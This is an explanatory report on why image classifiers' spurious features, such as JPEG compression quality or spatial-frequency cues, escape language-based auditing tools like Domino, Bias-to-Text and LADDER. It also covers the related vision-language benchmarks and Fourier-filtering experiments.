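# Spurious features that resist description in natural language

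## Shortcuts, word-based audits and what makes a feature describable

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "melanoma". Engineers train it instead of writing its rules. They supply many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its labels match the supplied ones as often as possible. In this report, a *feature* is any measurable property of an input that a model can use to predict the label. The outline of a horse is a feature, and so is the average brightness of the picture's bottom left corner.

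Training rewards only correct labels, so a model can learn any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the object in the image. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) recall a well-known case in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* About a fifth of the horse images in Pascal VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, carried a printed source tag, and models used the tag to recognise horses. The tag is a *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason the task intends. A shortcut can fail when the data change, for example when horse photographs from another source lack the tag.

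*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning in terms of probability. The input has a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, and *y* is the thing to predict. In training, *s* adds information about *y* beyond what *c* provides, so P(*y* | *c*, *s*) differs from P(*y* | *c*). In deployment, *s* adds none, so the two are equal. Shortcut learning then means that the predictor relies on *s*. This is slightly narrower than the verbal definition, because it excludes a source tag that still accompanies horses in deployment. Neither definition mentions what people can see or put into words.

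A model may rely on one feature even when another predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) drew images containing one circle and one square, each with a colour that partly predicted the class, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a standard network, relied more on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. On simpler artificial data, linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse. Hermann and colleagues suggest that size may explain why networks so often rely on the background, which tends to fill more of a photograph than the object does. In another familiar case, networks trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, classify mostly by texture, whereas people use shape. Such a network might mistake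 a wrinkled, hairless cat for an elephant.

Ordinary testing does not catch these shortcuts, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so the shortcut works on them too. Accuracy looks excellent until the model is tested on pictures from elsewhere. People audit models to find the shortcut before that happens, while they can still change the data or the training.

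A *language-based auditor* is a tool that looks for a model's spurious features or failures and represents or reports them in words. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, mention two designs. One extracts common keywords from the examples a classifier gets wrong, and the other asks a large language model to discover the biases directly. Such tools rely on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, or on a contrastive image-text encoder such as CLIP, which places images and matching captions close together in one vector space. They are appealing because a finding like "fails on horses without a source tag" needs no further interpretation, and somebody can act on it the same day. However, they can report only what they can put into words.

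### Two technical notions

*Spatial frequency* is how fast brightness varies across an image. In a photograph of a striped deckchair on a beach, brightness changes once from the sky down to the sand, perhaps a dozen times across the stripes, and hundreds of times across the threads of the canvas. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Every image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies and directions, so an engineer can remove some of the waves and add the rest back together. Wang and colleagues do this to networks' test images, keeping about 5% of the frequencies. If a network still recognises a class from those frequencies, they are a *frequency shortcut*, which Wang and colleagues describe as hard to detect by looking at the images.

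An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to change a model's prediction. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, retells the standard example, in which adding a faint, calculated pattern of pixel changes to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The photograph looks the same to a person. Later experiments suggest that such perturbations often act on *non-robust features*, which are patterns that people do not notice but that predict labels on ordinary photographs.

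Buckner connects this to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Goodman invented the predicate "grue", meaning green before some date and blue after it, and asked why people generalise from "emeralds are green" but never from "emeralds are grue". W. V. Quine answered that evolution had tuned human perception to some similarities and not others. If Quine is right, there is no particular reason to expect people to notice and have words for the properties that separate one class of photographs from another.

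### What makes a feature describable

In this report, a *describable feature* is one that a natural-language sentence can convey well enough for a reader to sort new images by it. Having a name does not by itself make a feature describable.

The closest thing to a theory of what makes a feature describable comes from the study of sensory vocabulary. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, separate three notions that the phrase "can be put into words" tends to blur. Linguistic codability is whether a language has an expression that is true exactly when the property is present. Efficient codability is how briefly, quickly and consistently speakers name a thing. Communication accuracy is how well a listener can identify what a speaker describes, for example by picking a colour out of an array. Communication accuracy matters most for an audit report, because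 its readers have to identify a feature from the report's description.

Speakers who lack a word for a property can always describe it loosely. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue, and a speaker might compare a blue thing to shallow sea over sand. The listener then has to guess how shallow the sea is, and whether the comparison is about colour or something else, such as texture. A reader has to make similar guesses when an auditor reports "a slightly grainy, old-photo look".

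Some things are hard to describe even when everyone can see them. Levinson and Majid observe that it is easy to describe a vase but hard to describe your grandmother's face well enough for a stranger to meet her at the station. The difficulty may lie partly in how the mind connects vision to speech and partly in language itself. Vocabularies are finite, words pick out categories, and sentences are poor at conveying measurements or relating more than two or three things at once. Describing a face would require conveying many exact distances, and describing a particular set of spatial frequencies would require similar precision. Levinson and Majid do not discuss image statistics, but their account suggests the same difficulty would arise there.

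Describability depends on who is talking to whom as well as on the feature, and little about it seems to be fixed at the level of whole senses. For *The differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) collected 44,091 descriptions of colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells from 313 people in 20 languages. They scored each stimulus by the chance that two descriptions drawn from the same community agree. English speakers agreed well on colours, shapes and sounds and badly on touch, taste and smell. Speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, agreed most on smells and least on shapes. The 20 languages produced 13 different rankings of the senses, and cultural preoccupations explained part of the variation.

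Even within a single language, whether a feature can be described depends on the reader's expertise. JPEG is a file format that saves space by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting controls how much it discards. To an image engineer, "JPEG quality 60" is an exact description. The engineer can save any photograph at that setting, or write a program that sorts files by it, and so can test a classifier for the cue within an hour. Most other readers could not use the phrase to sort images, so the feature is describable only to specialists, and even they would probably sort with software rather than by eye.

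Texture lies between these extremes, and researchers have studied its vocabulary. Bhushan and colleagues (1997), in *The Texture Lexicon*, asked people to group English texture words and found eleven clusters. Three dimensions accounted for most of the structure: repetitive or not, linear or circular, and simple or complex. When people matched words with pictures, the association was firm but well short of perfect, at 0.63 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, cut 98 of these words to 47 for a labelled dataset. They dropped "corrugated" because it describes surface shape or touch and "messy" because it was too subjective, and they merged "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed".

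Wu, Timm and Maji (2020), in *Describing Textures using Natural Language*, then let people describe the same pictures freely. They used 22,435 distinct phrases, of which only 655 occurred ten times or more in the training portion. People have plenty to say about textures, but they share only a small set of phrases for saying it. The models of that time, trained on these descriptions, also failed to attach properties to the right element, such as a colour to the dots that had it.

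### Three ways to go unreported

An audit report can omit a feature because no ordinary words convey it, because the auditor cannot perceive it even though words for it exist, or because the auditor could perceive and name it but does not mention it. These failures need different remedies, and three cues illustrate how they differ.

Suppose first that a classifier recognises cows by the grass under them. Grass is easy to name, and any current vision-language model can see it, but the risk is that nobody mentions it. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) compared captions with exhaustive annotations of the same photographs and found that a caption mentioned on average 2.7 of about 8 main objects. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain such gaps by the ordinary conventions of conversation, in which speakers are brief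 and leave out the obvious. They studied spatial relations, counting, negation and time, but the same reasoning readily applies to backgrounds. Larger datasets do not help, because the people writing the captions still follow these conventions.

Models also leave things out. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a model caption a picture, then had a second, text-only model answer questions about the picture from the caption alone. For strong proprietary models, scores fell by 9.2 to 16.4% compared with answering from the image. Some of that loss may come from the text-only model, but the captioning models had shown that they could answer from the picture, so much of it must be information they perceived and left out. Asking for more detail helps. Kamath and colleagues found that annotators looking at the same pictures mentioned counts and spatial relations two to three times as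 often when given more demanding instructions. An auditor can also get an answer by asking whether a picture contains grass, but it has to suspect that grass matters before it can ask.

Suppose the photographs of one class happen to show a finely woven cloth, and the classifier responds to threads of one particular spacing and direction. The word "woven" describes part of this feature, but a reader who sorts photographs by it will also select many cloths that the classifier doesn't respond to. The spacing is a measurement, and everyday English has no compact way to convey it. A vision-language model may also miss the weave altogether if it shrinks the picture before processing it.

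The last cue is the interpolation method, which software uses to compute new pixel values from old ones when it resizes a picture. One method copies the nearest old pixel, others blend several neighbours, and each leaves slight regularities in how adjacent pixels relate. Ordinary language has no words for these regularities. Engineers have names for the methods, such as "bicubic", but a name is little use to an auditor, human or machine, that cannot see the difference.

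Vision-language models struggle to identify image degradations that have names. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) applied 27 distortions at five strengths to 100 photographs and asked 18 models to pick the right type and strength from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 61.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored 51.6%. A majority vote of three people with imaging experience scored 65.7%, so people find the task hard too. Compression was among the hardest categories, although plain JPEG was among the easier distortions. GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% on the mildest distortions and 72.9% on the strongest, which suggests that models may struggle with faint traces, but the best model scored 64.7% on the mildest.

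These figures may understate or overstate how well a model would do in an audit. The scoring is strict, because a model that recognises JPEG damage but misjudges its strength gets no credit. But the question also supplies the candidate names, whereas an auditor has to think of compression unprompted. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) gives an example of a model failing without such prompting. The model was built to judge image quality, yet it described a compression-damaged picture as having "No specific distortion". A model affected by a trace may still be unable to report it. According to *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025), differences in JPEG quality above 70 are largely invisible to people, yet they changed the ranking of vision-language models on a test of visual perception.

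### Availability and reliance

Finding a cue in the data is still not finding a fault in the model. *Availability* means that a feature is present and predictive in the data. *Reliance* means that a given model's predictions change when the feature is changed. (Hermann and colleagues use "availability" for something else, namely how easily a network can extract a feature.)

Interpolation is a good example of the difference. Ramos and colleagues took 47 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier to predict from those numbers which of four interpolation methods had produced the picture. With the best encoders, its accuracy was well above the 25% expected from guessing. They then tied the interpolation method to the classes, so that each test picture shared its method either with only the training pictures of its own class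 or with only those of the other classes. They labelled each test picture using the training pictures most similar to it. In most cases, the accuracy of the labels hardly changed. When they tied JPEG compression to the classes in the same way, accuracy changed more than for any other kind of processing they tried.

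## How a word-based audit loses a feature

In a hypothetical example, a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs. Its cat photographs come from a website that saves pictures at JPEG quality 60, and its dog photographs come from one that saves them at 95. Most of the cat photographs therefore have faint compression damage that most of the dog photographs lack, and the classifier learns to rely on it.

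This example is invented, but it differs only slightly from a standard test. In MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by context, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. Kim, Mo and colleagues ran their auditing tool, Bias-to-Text, on such a classifier in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023). It produced keywords such as "street" and "parked" for cats, and "room" and "sleeping" for dogs. These words describe the outdoor cats and indoor dogs that the classifier tends to get wrong, so a reader can guess the shortcut from them. If the shortcut were the JPEG cue instead of the background, Bias-to-Text would probably return nothing useful. Two other well-known designs, Domino and LADDER, would probably also miss the cue, though at different steps.

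All three tools start from the classifier's mistakes, so they need some to work with. Suppose the validation set, the labelled pictures that engineers hold back from training, contains 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs. If every cat came from the first website and every dog from the second, the damage would predict the label perfectly, and the audit would have almost no errors to examine. Suppose instead that 100 of the cats are clean and 100 of the dogs are damaged. The correlation between damage and label is then 0.8, the top of the range that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used in *Domino* when they planted shortcuts of this kind to test their tool.

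Suppose also that the classifier labels 60 of the 100 clean cat pictures as dogs. It also gets 40 of the 900 damaged cat pictures wrong, for ordinary reasons such as a curtain hiding half the cat. An auditor looking at the cat pictures then has 100 errors, and 60 of them share the property that the picture is undamaged.

### Domino

Domino first uses an image encoder (CLIP's, for ordinary photographs) to turn every picture into a vector. The compression cue can survive this step, since encoders retain a good deal of information about how software has processed a picture. Eyuboglu and colleagues then reduce long vectors to 128 numbers for speed, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the pictures differ most. This step may already remove some of the cue, because photographs of cats differ greatly in breed, pose and furniture and probably much less in compression.

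The next step sorts the pictures into clusters. Each cluster *j* has its own typical vectors, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. A picture with vector *z*, label *y* and prediction *ŷ* fits cluster *j* to the degree

P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much weight the label and prediction get relative to the picture's content. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at 10, which favours clusters containing a single kind of error, even if the pictures look rather different. The procedure fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which predictions and labels disagree most. In the example, at least one of these will almost certainly consist of cats misclassified as dogs. The 60 clean cats are there, mixed with the half-hidden ones, so the slice is still present as a group of pictures.

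A simple method can collect the examples that a model gets wrong because of a shortcut. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried a baseline that sorts examples by true label and prediction, such as "cat, predicted dog". On slices caused by a correlation in the training data, it beat their own mixture model. The difficult part is working out what the misclassified cats have in common.

Domino does this by subtraction. It averages the vectors in the slice, subtracts the average vector of the class, and returns the phrase *t* from a prepared list that gives the highest value of

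*t* · (mean of slice − mean of class)

In the example, 60% of the pictures in the slice are clean, compared with 10% of all cat pictures. If clean cats otherwise resemble damaged ones, the subtraction removes what cats have in common and leaves half of the difference between the CLIP embeddings of a clean cat and a damaged one. This makes the cue easier to pick out than it was at the start.

Domino loses the feature when it picks a description from a list of phrases. For ImageNet photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by attaching "a photo of" to each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For faces, they had a language model fill the gaps in thirty templates, then kept the 10,000 of 100,000 phrases to which the model assigned the highest probability, which tends to exclude odd descriptions. Neither list is likely to contain a phrase that means "saved at high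 JPEG quality". Domino still returns the closest match, however poor, so if the misclassified cat photographs happen to include a few more armchairs than usual, it may return "armchair".

A user would have trouble recognising that answer as a failure, because Domino often fails to find a good word even when one exists. On correlation slices in natural photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 41.0% of cases and among the top ten in 55.4%.

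### Bias-to-Text

Kim and colleagues objected to prepared lists because a tool that matches errors to a fixed vocabulary can find only what that vocabulary contains. Their method, Bias-to-Text, generates its own keywords instead. A captioning model describes each misclassified picture, and a keyword-extraction program picks out up to 20 words or short phrases that the captions have in common. CLIP then checks whether each keyword fits the misclassified pictures better than the correctly classified ones.

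The compression cue is usually lost in the first step, when a captioning model describes a clean picture and a damaged picture of a cat on a sofa in the same words. The cue is especially hard to find among the misclassified cats, because those pictures are the clean ones and hardly anybody writes that a photograph is undamaged. The misclassified dogs are in damaged pictures, so a captioner might occasionally write "a blurry photo of a dog". If enough captions did so, "blurry" could become a keyword, and an engineer might trace it back to compression.

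The check by CLIP is more promising. For a keyword *a* and a class's validation pictures *D*, the score is

s(*a*; *D*) = sim(*a*, *D*_wrong) − sim(*a*, *D*_correct)

where sim(*a*, *D*) is the average similarity between the keyword and the pictures:

sim(*a*, *D*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ f_image(*x*) · f_text(*a*), summed over the pictures *x* in *D*

Here f_image and f_text are CLIP's vectors for a picture and a text, scaled to length one. Kim and colleagues tested the score on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "species", which fits every bird, scored −0.09. Across the keywords for that class, the classifier tended to perform worse on matching pictures as the score rose (correlation −0.95), so the score measures the severity of the problem well for features with names.

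It would also work on the cats, up to a point. Suppose that some word, say "crisp", has an average similarity of *u* to clean cats and *v* to damaged ones, whether or not the classifier got them right. Of the 100 wrong cats, 60 are clean, and of the 900 correct cats, 40 are. The score is then

(0.60*u* + 0.40*v*) − (0.044*u* + 0.956*v*) ≈ 0.56 (*u* − *v*)

The score depends on how strongly the errors concentrate among clean pictures and how much closer CLIP places one kind of picture, clean or damaged, to the word than the other. If CLIP places both equally close to "crisp", the score is zero no matter how heavily the classifier relies on compression. If CLIP separates them, the score could confirm the diagnosis, but someone would first have to propose "crisp", because the captions don't supply it.

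Changing the captioner may not help much. Kim and colleagues tried five captioning models, and all of them led to "man" for faces and to "forest" and "beach" for birds. The models differed over finer words of the same sort, such as "rainforest" and "lake". If every keyword scored close to zero, the list could still show that the classifier fails on many cats for reasons that none of the words capture. Bias-to-Text does not report these unexplained failures, so the user would have to notice them.

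### LADDER

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the classifier's internal vectors instead of the picture. This should help, because a classifier that relies on compression has to represent it somewhere. LADDER translates those vectors into CLIP's space with a linear map. It fits the map on the training pictures by minimising the average squared distance between each translated vector and CLIP's vector for the same picture.

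The fit could go wrong on the cats and dogs. Damage and cats go together in the training data, so the classifier's response to damage helps predict CLIP's response to cats. A least-squares fit will use this correlation, and the map will tend to translate "damaged" as "cat". Ghosh and colleagues don't examine such a case, but clean cats would probably look less like cats after translation.

LADDER then subtracts the average translated vector of the wrong cats from that of the correct cats and retrieves the captions closest to the difference, 200 of them for natural photographs. This finds what the correct pictures have and the wrong ones lack. LADDER would therefore be searching for compression damage, which at least has a name, while Bias-to-Text would be searching for the absence of damage. But a captioning model wrote the captions, and if none of them mentions damage, LADDER can't retrieve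 one that does and may return 200 captions about cats instead.

A large language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the sentences but not the pictures. It generates hypotheses about the classifier's bias, each with five sentences for testing it. GPT-4o could propose JPEG compression from general knowledge, but nothing in 200 sentences about cats on sofas points to it. Ghosh and colleagues also keep words such as "background" out of their instructions to avoid revealing the answer.

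LADDER's last step tests each hypothesis. It collects the pictures that match the test sentences poorly and checks whether the classifier's error rate on them is at least 10% above its rate for the class. A wrong guess, such as "sofas", should usually fail, but the test can't supply the right guess. An engineer who already suspected compression could test the sentence "a heavily compressed photo of a cat", but the result would again depend on whether CLIP separates heavily compressed pictures from others.

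Sentences let LADDER find features that single keywords cannot express. Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and LADDER identified the arrangement. The captions in that test described the arrangement explicitly, which captions of real photographs often fail to do. In another experiment, they replaced the retrieved captions with descriptions by LLaVA, a vision-language model, and results on natural photographs were about as good. They prompted LLaVA with "Describe the image", which does not mention compression. An auditor could easily add a question about it, but whether that would help depends on how well the models can answer.

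### Asking a model about image quality

The most detailed results come from Goyal and colleagues' DistortBench, where the best model scored 61.9%, close to the 65.7% for the majority vote of three people. The human score comes from only 256 of the 13,500 questions, and its margin of error (59.4% to 71.5%) includes the best model's score. Individually, the three people averaged 60.2%, and all three gave different answers on 9% of the pictures.

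The scores measure naming less well than they seem to, because of how Goyal and colleagues designed the incorrect answer options. One option has the right distortion type at the wrong strength, one has the wrong type at the right strength, and one has both wrong. A model that recognised every distortion but could not judge strength at all would score 50%. Since a correct answer requires the right type, the best model picked the right type at least 61.9% of the time, and possibly much more often.

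The answer options can also reveal the correct answer. The right distortion type appears in two options, as does the right strength, and usually only the correct answer combines them. In Goyal and colleagues' example question, the options are mild Gaussian blur, moderate lens blur, moderate Gaussian blur and very strong JPEG damage, so one can pick moderate Gaussian blur without seeing the picture. GPT-5.4 did much better on strong distortions than on mild ones, so it was evidently using the picture, but some of the scores may overstate how well the models perceive distortions.

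Accuracy depended heavily on the type of distortion. Averaged over the models, it was 67% for Gaussian blur and 66% for impulse noise (scattered bright and dark dots), but below 27%, close to guessing, for the marks left by noise-removal software. Plain JPEG was among the easier distortions, which is mildly encouraging for the cat example. Letting a model reason at length before answering lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons, to 58.2% for the best model. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

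*Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* tests whether models can name what distortion, if any, a picture has. The pictures came from four collections and were sorted into eight classes: blur, noise, brightness, compression, contrast, colourfulness, jitter and clean. Q-Instruct, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to assess image quality, named the class correctly for 9.05% of the test pictures, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Its answers were heavily skewed towards "blur" and "jitter". The general-purpose model mPLUG-Owl2 was correct for 14.92%, even with the eight options listed in the question, and mostly answered "blur".

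Then the researchers trained different parts of mPLUG-Owl2 on 14,306 labelled examples. Training the image encoder alone raised accuracy to 83.43%, and training it together with some of the language layers raised it to 91.45%. Training only the language model, with the image encoder unchanged, still reached 74.24%. The unchanged encoder must therefore have been passing on much of the information needed to tell the distortions apart, and the language model had not learned which words went with it. The accuracies after training may be somewhat too high, because the researchers divided the pictures at random, and different distorted versions of the same photograph probably ended up in both the training and the test data. The models are also small and now old. But if newer models have the same weakness, training can correct much of it for any distortion that someone thinks to label.

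A tool could score perfectly on such tests and still miss the feature in an audit. An auditor has to think of compression without a list of options or a hint that the picture is distorted, and then compare groups of pictures. Every picture in the cat-and-dog data is a JPEG, so "this photograph shows slight JPEG compression" would be true of nearly all of them and would reveal nothing. The auditor needs to find that the misclassified cats are less compressed than the correctly classified ones. A tool that describes pictures one at a time will find this only if its descriptions distinguish quality 60 from quality 95.

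### When these tools do find low-level causes

Bias-to-Text has had some success with corrupted pictures. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions. They mixed corrupted pictures with an equal number of originals and looked for keywords in the errors of a classifier trained on clean ones. For artificial snow, a reader could diagnose the corruption from the top keywords, which were "snow falling" (score 3.05) and "rain falling" (2.58).

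For artificial frost, the leading keywords were "room", "glass" and "window", with scores between 0.81 and 0.97. Kim and colleagues explain "window" by noting that the frosted pictures look like scenes behind a frozen pane. The word reasonably describes one such picture, but a reader who sorted new photographs by "window" would find many pictures of windows and miss most of the frosted ones.

ImageNet-C also includes images corrupted by JPEG compression, blur and noise, but the published keyword lists cover only snow and frost. Those two corruptions resemble things that people photograph and that captioning models have learned to mention. The test also differs from the cat-and-dog case because frost makes the classifier fail by being present, rather than acting as a shortcut, so the misclassified images at least contain something unusual to describe. Results are much worse on types of images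 that captioning models have had little training on. On chest X-rays, the captioner that Kim and colleagues used produced phrases such as "broken nose".

LADDER offers a better way to catch compression, which is to examine the data stored with an image instead of the image itself. Medical image files carry a header that records how a machine made and stored the image. Ghosh and colleagues took a classifier that detects breast cancer in mammograms and listed the file data for correctly classified cancer patients, including the patient's age, an identifier for the machine and the "photometric interpretation", a field that records whether low pixel values mean black or white. The language model proposed fields that might matter, and Ghosh and colleagues checked each against the classifier's accuracy. They found a gap of 10% between the two photometric settings and 19.5% between patients over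 70 and the rest.

The same method would quickly solve the cat-and-dog case. The feature has a name, JPEG quality, and software can estimate it from tables stored in the file. If that estimate were listed beside each picture, a simple comparison would show 96% accuracy on cats saved at quality 60 and 40% on cats saved at 95.

Somebody has to include the field, and the field has to survive in the file. If an engineer had converted every picture to PNG, which is lossless, the damage would remain in the pixels, but the file would no longer record the original quality setting. A gap in accuracy shows only that the classifier does worse on one group. Age, machine and storage format may be correlated in a hospital's records, and Ghosh and colleagues compared groups without changing the setting in a given image. With JPEG, an engineer can test reliance directly by resaving the clean cat pictures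 at quality 60 and checking whether the classifier now recognises the cats.

### Why benchmarks for these tools don't reveal the problem

To measure how often an auditing tool succeeds, researchers need classifiers with known faults. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases for this purpose and built the slices from existing labels: 40 facial attributes in a collection of celebrity photographs, the hierarchy of object names in ImageNet, and medical annotations for X-rays and brain recordings. Every slice therefore had a name before the test began. They did this deliberately to guarantee that each slice matched a concept an expert would recognise, which their definition of the task requires.

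Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran tests that exclude unnamed features even more completely. A real classifier may have faults other than the planted one, which makes it hard to score a tool that finds one of those, so they simulated classifiers by drawing predictions at random, with a higher error rate inside the planted slice than outside it. For natural photographs, such a classifier was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside. Its errors depended only on the annotations, so it could not have relied on compression or anything else in the pixels.

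Scoring the descriptions also requires names. A description counted as correct if it matched the slice's name or a synonym in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The main tests of the other two tools are likewise limited to faults that have names. Kim and colleagues checked Bias-to-Text against known gender and background biases, and Ghosh and colleagues used those as well as chest tubes on X-rays and calcifications on mammograms. A tool that found every nameable fault and no others would score perfectly on all these tests.

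If a share *p* of a classifier's bad slices have names, and a tool finds named slices at rate *r* and unnamed ones at rate *q*, it finds *rp* + *q*(1 − *p*) of them overall. These benchmarks estimate *r*. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices. If half of a real classifier's bad slices had no name, and Domino found 36% of the named ones and none of the others, its overall rate would be 18%. The one-half figure is hypothetical, and the benchmarks can't be used to estimate the real share.

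Testing on slices that all have names may also have influenced how researchers design the tools. CLIP's vectors look like an obvious choice for such tests, and on the simulated classifiers they beat those of BiT, an encoder trained without captions. But Eyuboglu and colleagues found no difference between the two on classifiers they had actually trained. The classifier's own internal vectors did worse overall but came much closer on correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it. So a tool may not need language even to find slices that have names, and the classifier's own vectors could be the better place to look for those that don't.

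### What an empty result means

Researchers who build word-based audit tools are mostly frank about the tools' limits. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino will miss some failures and could give users a false sense of security. Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement to people and caution that captioning models may be uninformative in unusual domains. Ghosh and colleagues list dependence on captions as a limitation, and their broadest claim for LADDER is conditional: "Whenever a bias can be traced in language, LADDER can detect it".

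*VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) presents an interactive tool for auditing CLIP. A user enters two captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO", and browses clusters of pictures that CLIP ranks higher or lower under the second. Slyman and colleagues expect the groups that people find this way to reflect real biases, but they warn that the results "should not be used to argue the absence or non-existence of a bias", because the tool chooses its pictures using the model under audit. If CLIP cannot count, a search for "two people" will not find the right pictures, and the user will never see how CLIP treats them.

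Slyman and colleagues' user study suggests that organising pictures by meaning can also draw people's attention away from low-level features. They asked 22 people with experience in machine learning to find groups of pictures that CLIP treated differently, using either clusters of pictures with similar meanings or a plain sorted list. With the list, simple visual properties such as "black and white" or "blurry" made up 17% of the groups people found in the CEO task and 45% in a similar task about nice houses. With the clusters, the shares were 0% and 14%. Slyman and colleagues present this as an advantage, since people using the clusters more often found groups related to gender, skin tone or wealth. The clusters also led to larger and more coherent groups, but someone looking for a compression shortcut might have had a better chance with the list.

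Eyuboglu and colleagues advise Domino users to keep running ordinary tests on accurately labelled, representative data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, these tests help only if the data include enough cats from a website that saves its pictures at a different quality.

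## Frequency patterns and textures

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on JPEG compression can resave the clean images as JPEGs and check whether the predictions change. To test for cues made of fine detail or repeating patterns, the engineer can remove some of an image's spatial frequencies. Researchers have run such experiments for about a decade and have found some cues with obvious names and others with none.

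### Splitting an image into frequencies

The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. For a greyscale image *X* that is *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, use the standard definition:

F(*k*, *l*) = (1/√(*HW*)) Σ *X*(*h*, *w*) · e^(−2πi(*kw*/*W* + *lh*/*H*)), summed over all pixels

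Here *X*(*h*, *w*) is the brightness of one pixel, *k* is the number of times a wave repeats from left to right across the image, and *l* is the number of times it repeats from top to bottom. The formula multiplies the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products, so the total is large when brightness rises and falls in step with the wave. A photograph of an awning with 20 vertical stripes, taken head-on, gives a large value at *k* = 20 and *l* = 0. Each value is a complex number whose size (the amplitude) is the strength of the wave and whose angle (the phase) gives the position of its crests.

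The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly from these values. Filtering an image means setting some of the values to zero before rebuilding it. A low-pass filter keeps the values within some distance *r* of the lowest frequency, and a high-pass filter keeps the rest.

In natural photographs, power falls to about a quarter each time spatial frequency doubles. A photograph can therefore lose many of its high frequencies and look almost unchanged to people. But a network receives the pixel values as numbers and can learn even a very faint pattern if it reliably accompanies the label.

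Filtering experiments measure different things depending on which images researchers filter. If they filter both the training and test images, the experiment tests availability, and a high score means that the remaining frequencies contain enough information to predict the label. If they filter only the test images, the experiment comes closer to testing reliance, because it measures how an existing model performs without the removed frequencies. But the model may fail on filtered images simply because it was not trained on anything like them.

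### Detail that people barely see

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on filtered ImageNet images. With only high frequencies left, networks correctly classified about half of the test images into 1,000 classes, although the images were so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale them to make them visible in print. With only the lowest frequencies left, accuracy still exceeded 30%, although the images looked like globs of colour.

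That result concerns availability. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence of reliance. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the ordinary pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and then split test pictures into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. In eight pictures shown in the paper, the network labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part wrongly, even though a person can hardly tell the low-frequency part from the original. Because these examples were selected, they show that this happens but not how often.

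In another of their experiments, a network trained only on high-frequency parts scored 10% on ordinary pictures, no better than guessing, while one trained on the matching low-frequency parts scored 75%. Yin and colleagues found a score of 50% for high-frequency training, but they also tested their networks on high-frequency images. In an ordinary picture, the much stronger low frequencies may obscure the faint high-frequency patterns that the network has learned to use.

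Jo and Bengio measured the effect over whole test sets. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a low-pass version with the high frequencies removed and another with the same randomly chosen tenth of the frequencies deleted from every picture. Judging by the samples they print, the objects stayed easy to recognise in both. A 200-layer network trained on ordinary pictures misclassified 5.2% of ordinary test pictures and 23.4% of low-pass ones. A network trained on the randomly filtered pictures misclassified 5.9% of test pictures filtered the same way and 34.2% of low-pass ones.

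Neither network had been trained on low-pass pictures, which must explain some of these errors. But the pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them correctly. When Jo and Bengio trained a network on all three versions together, its error on low-pass pictures dropped to 7.3%. The other networks had therefore learned to depend on detail that they didn't need.

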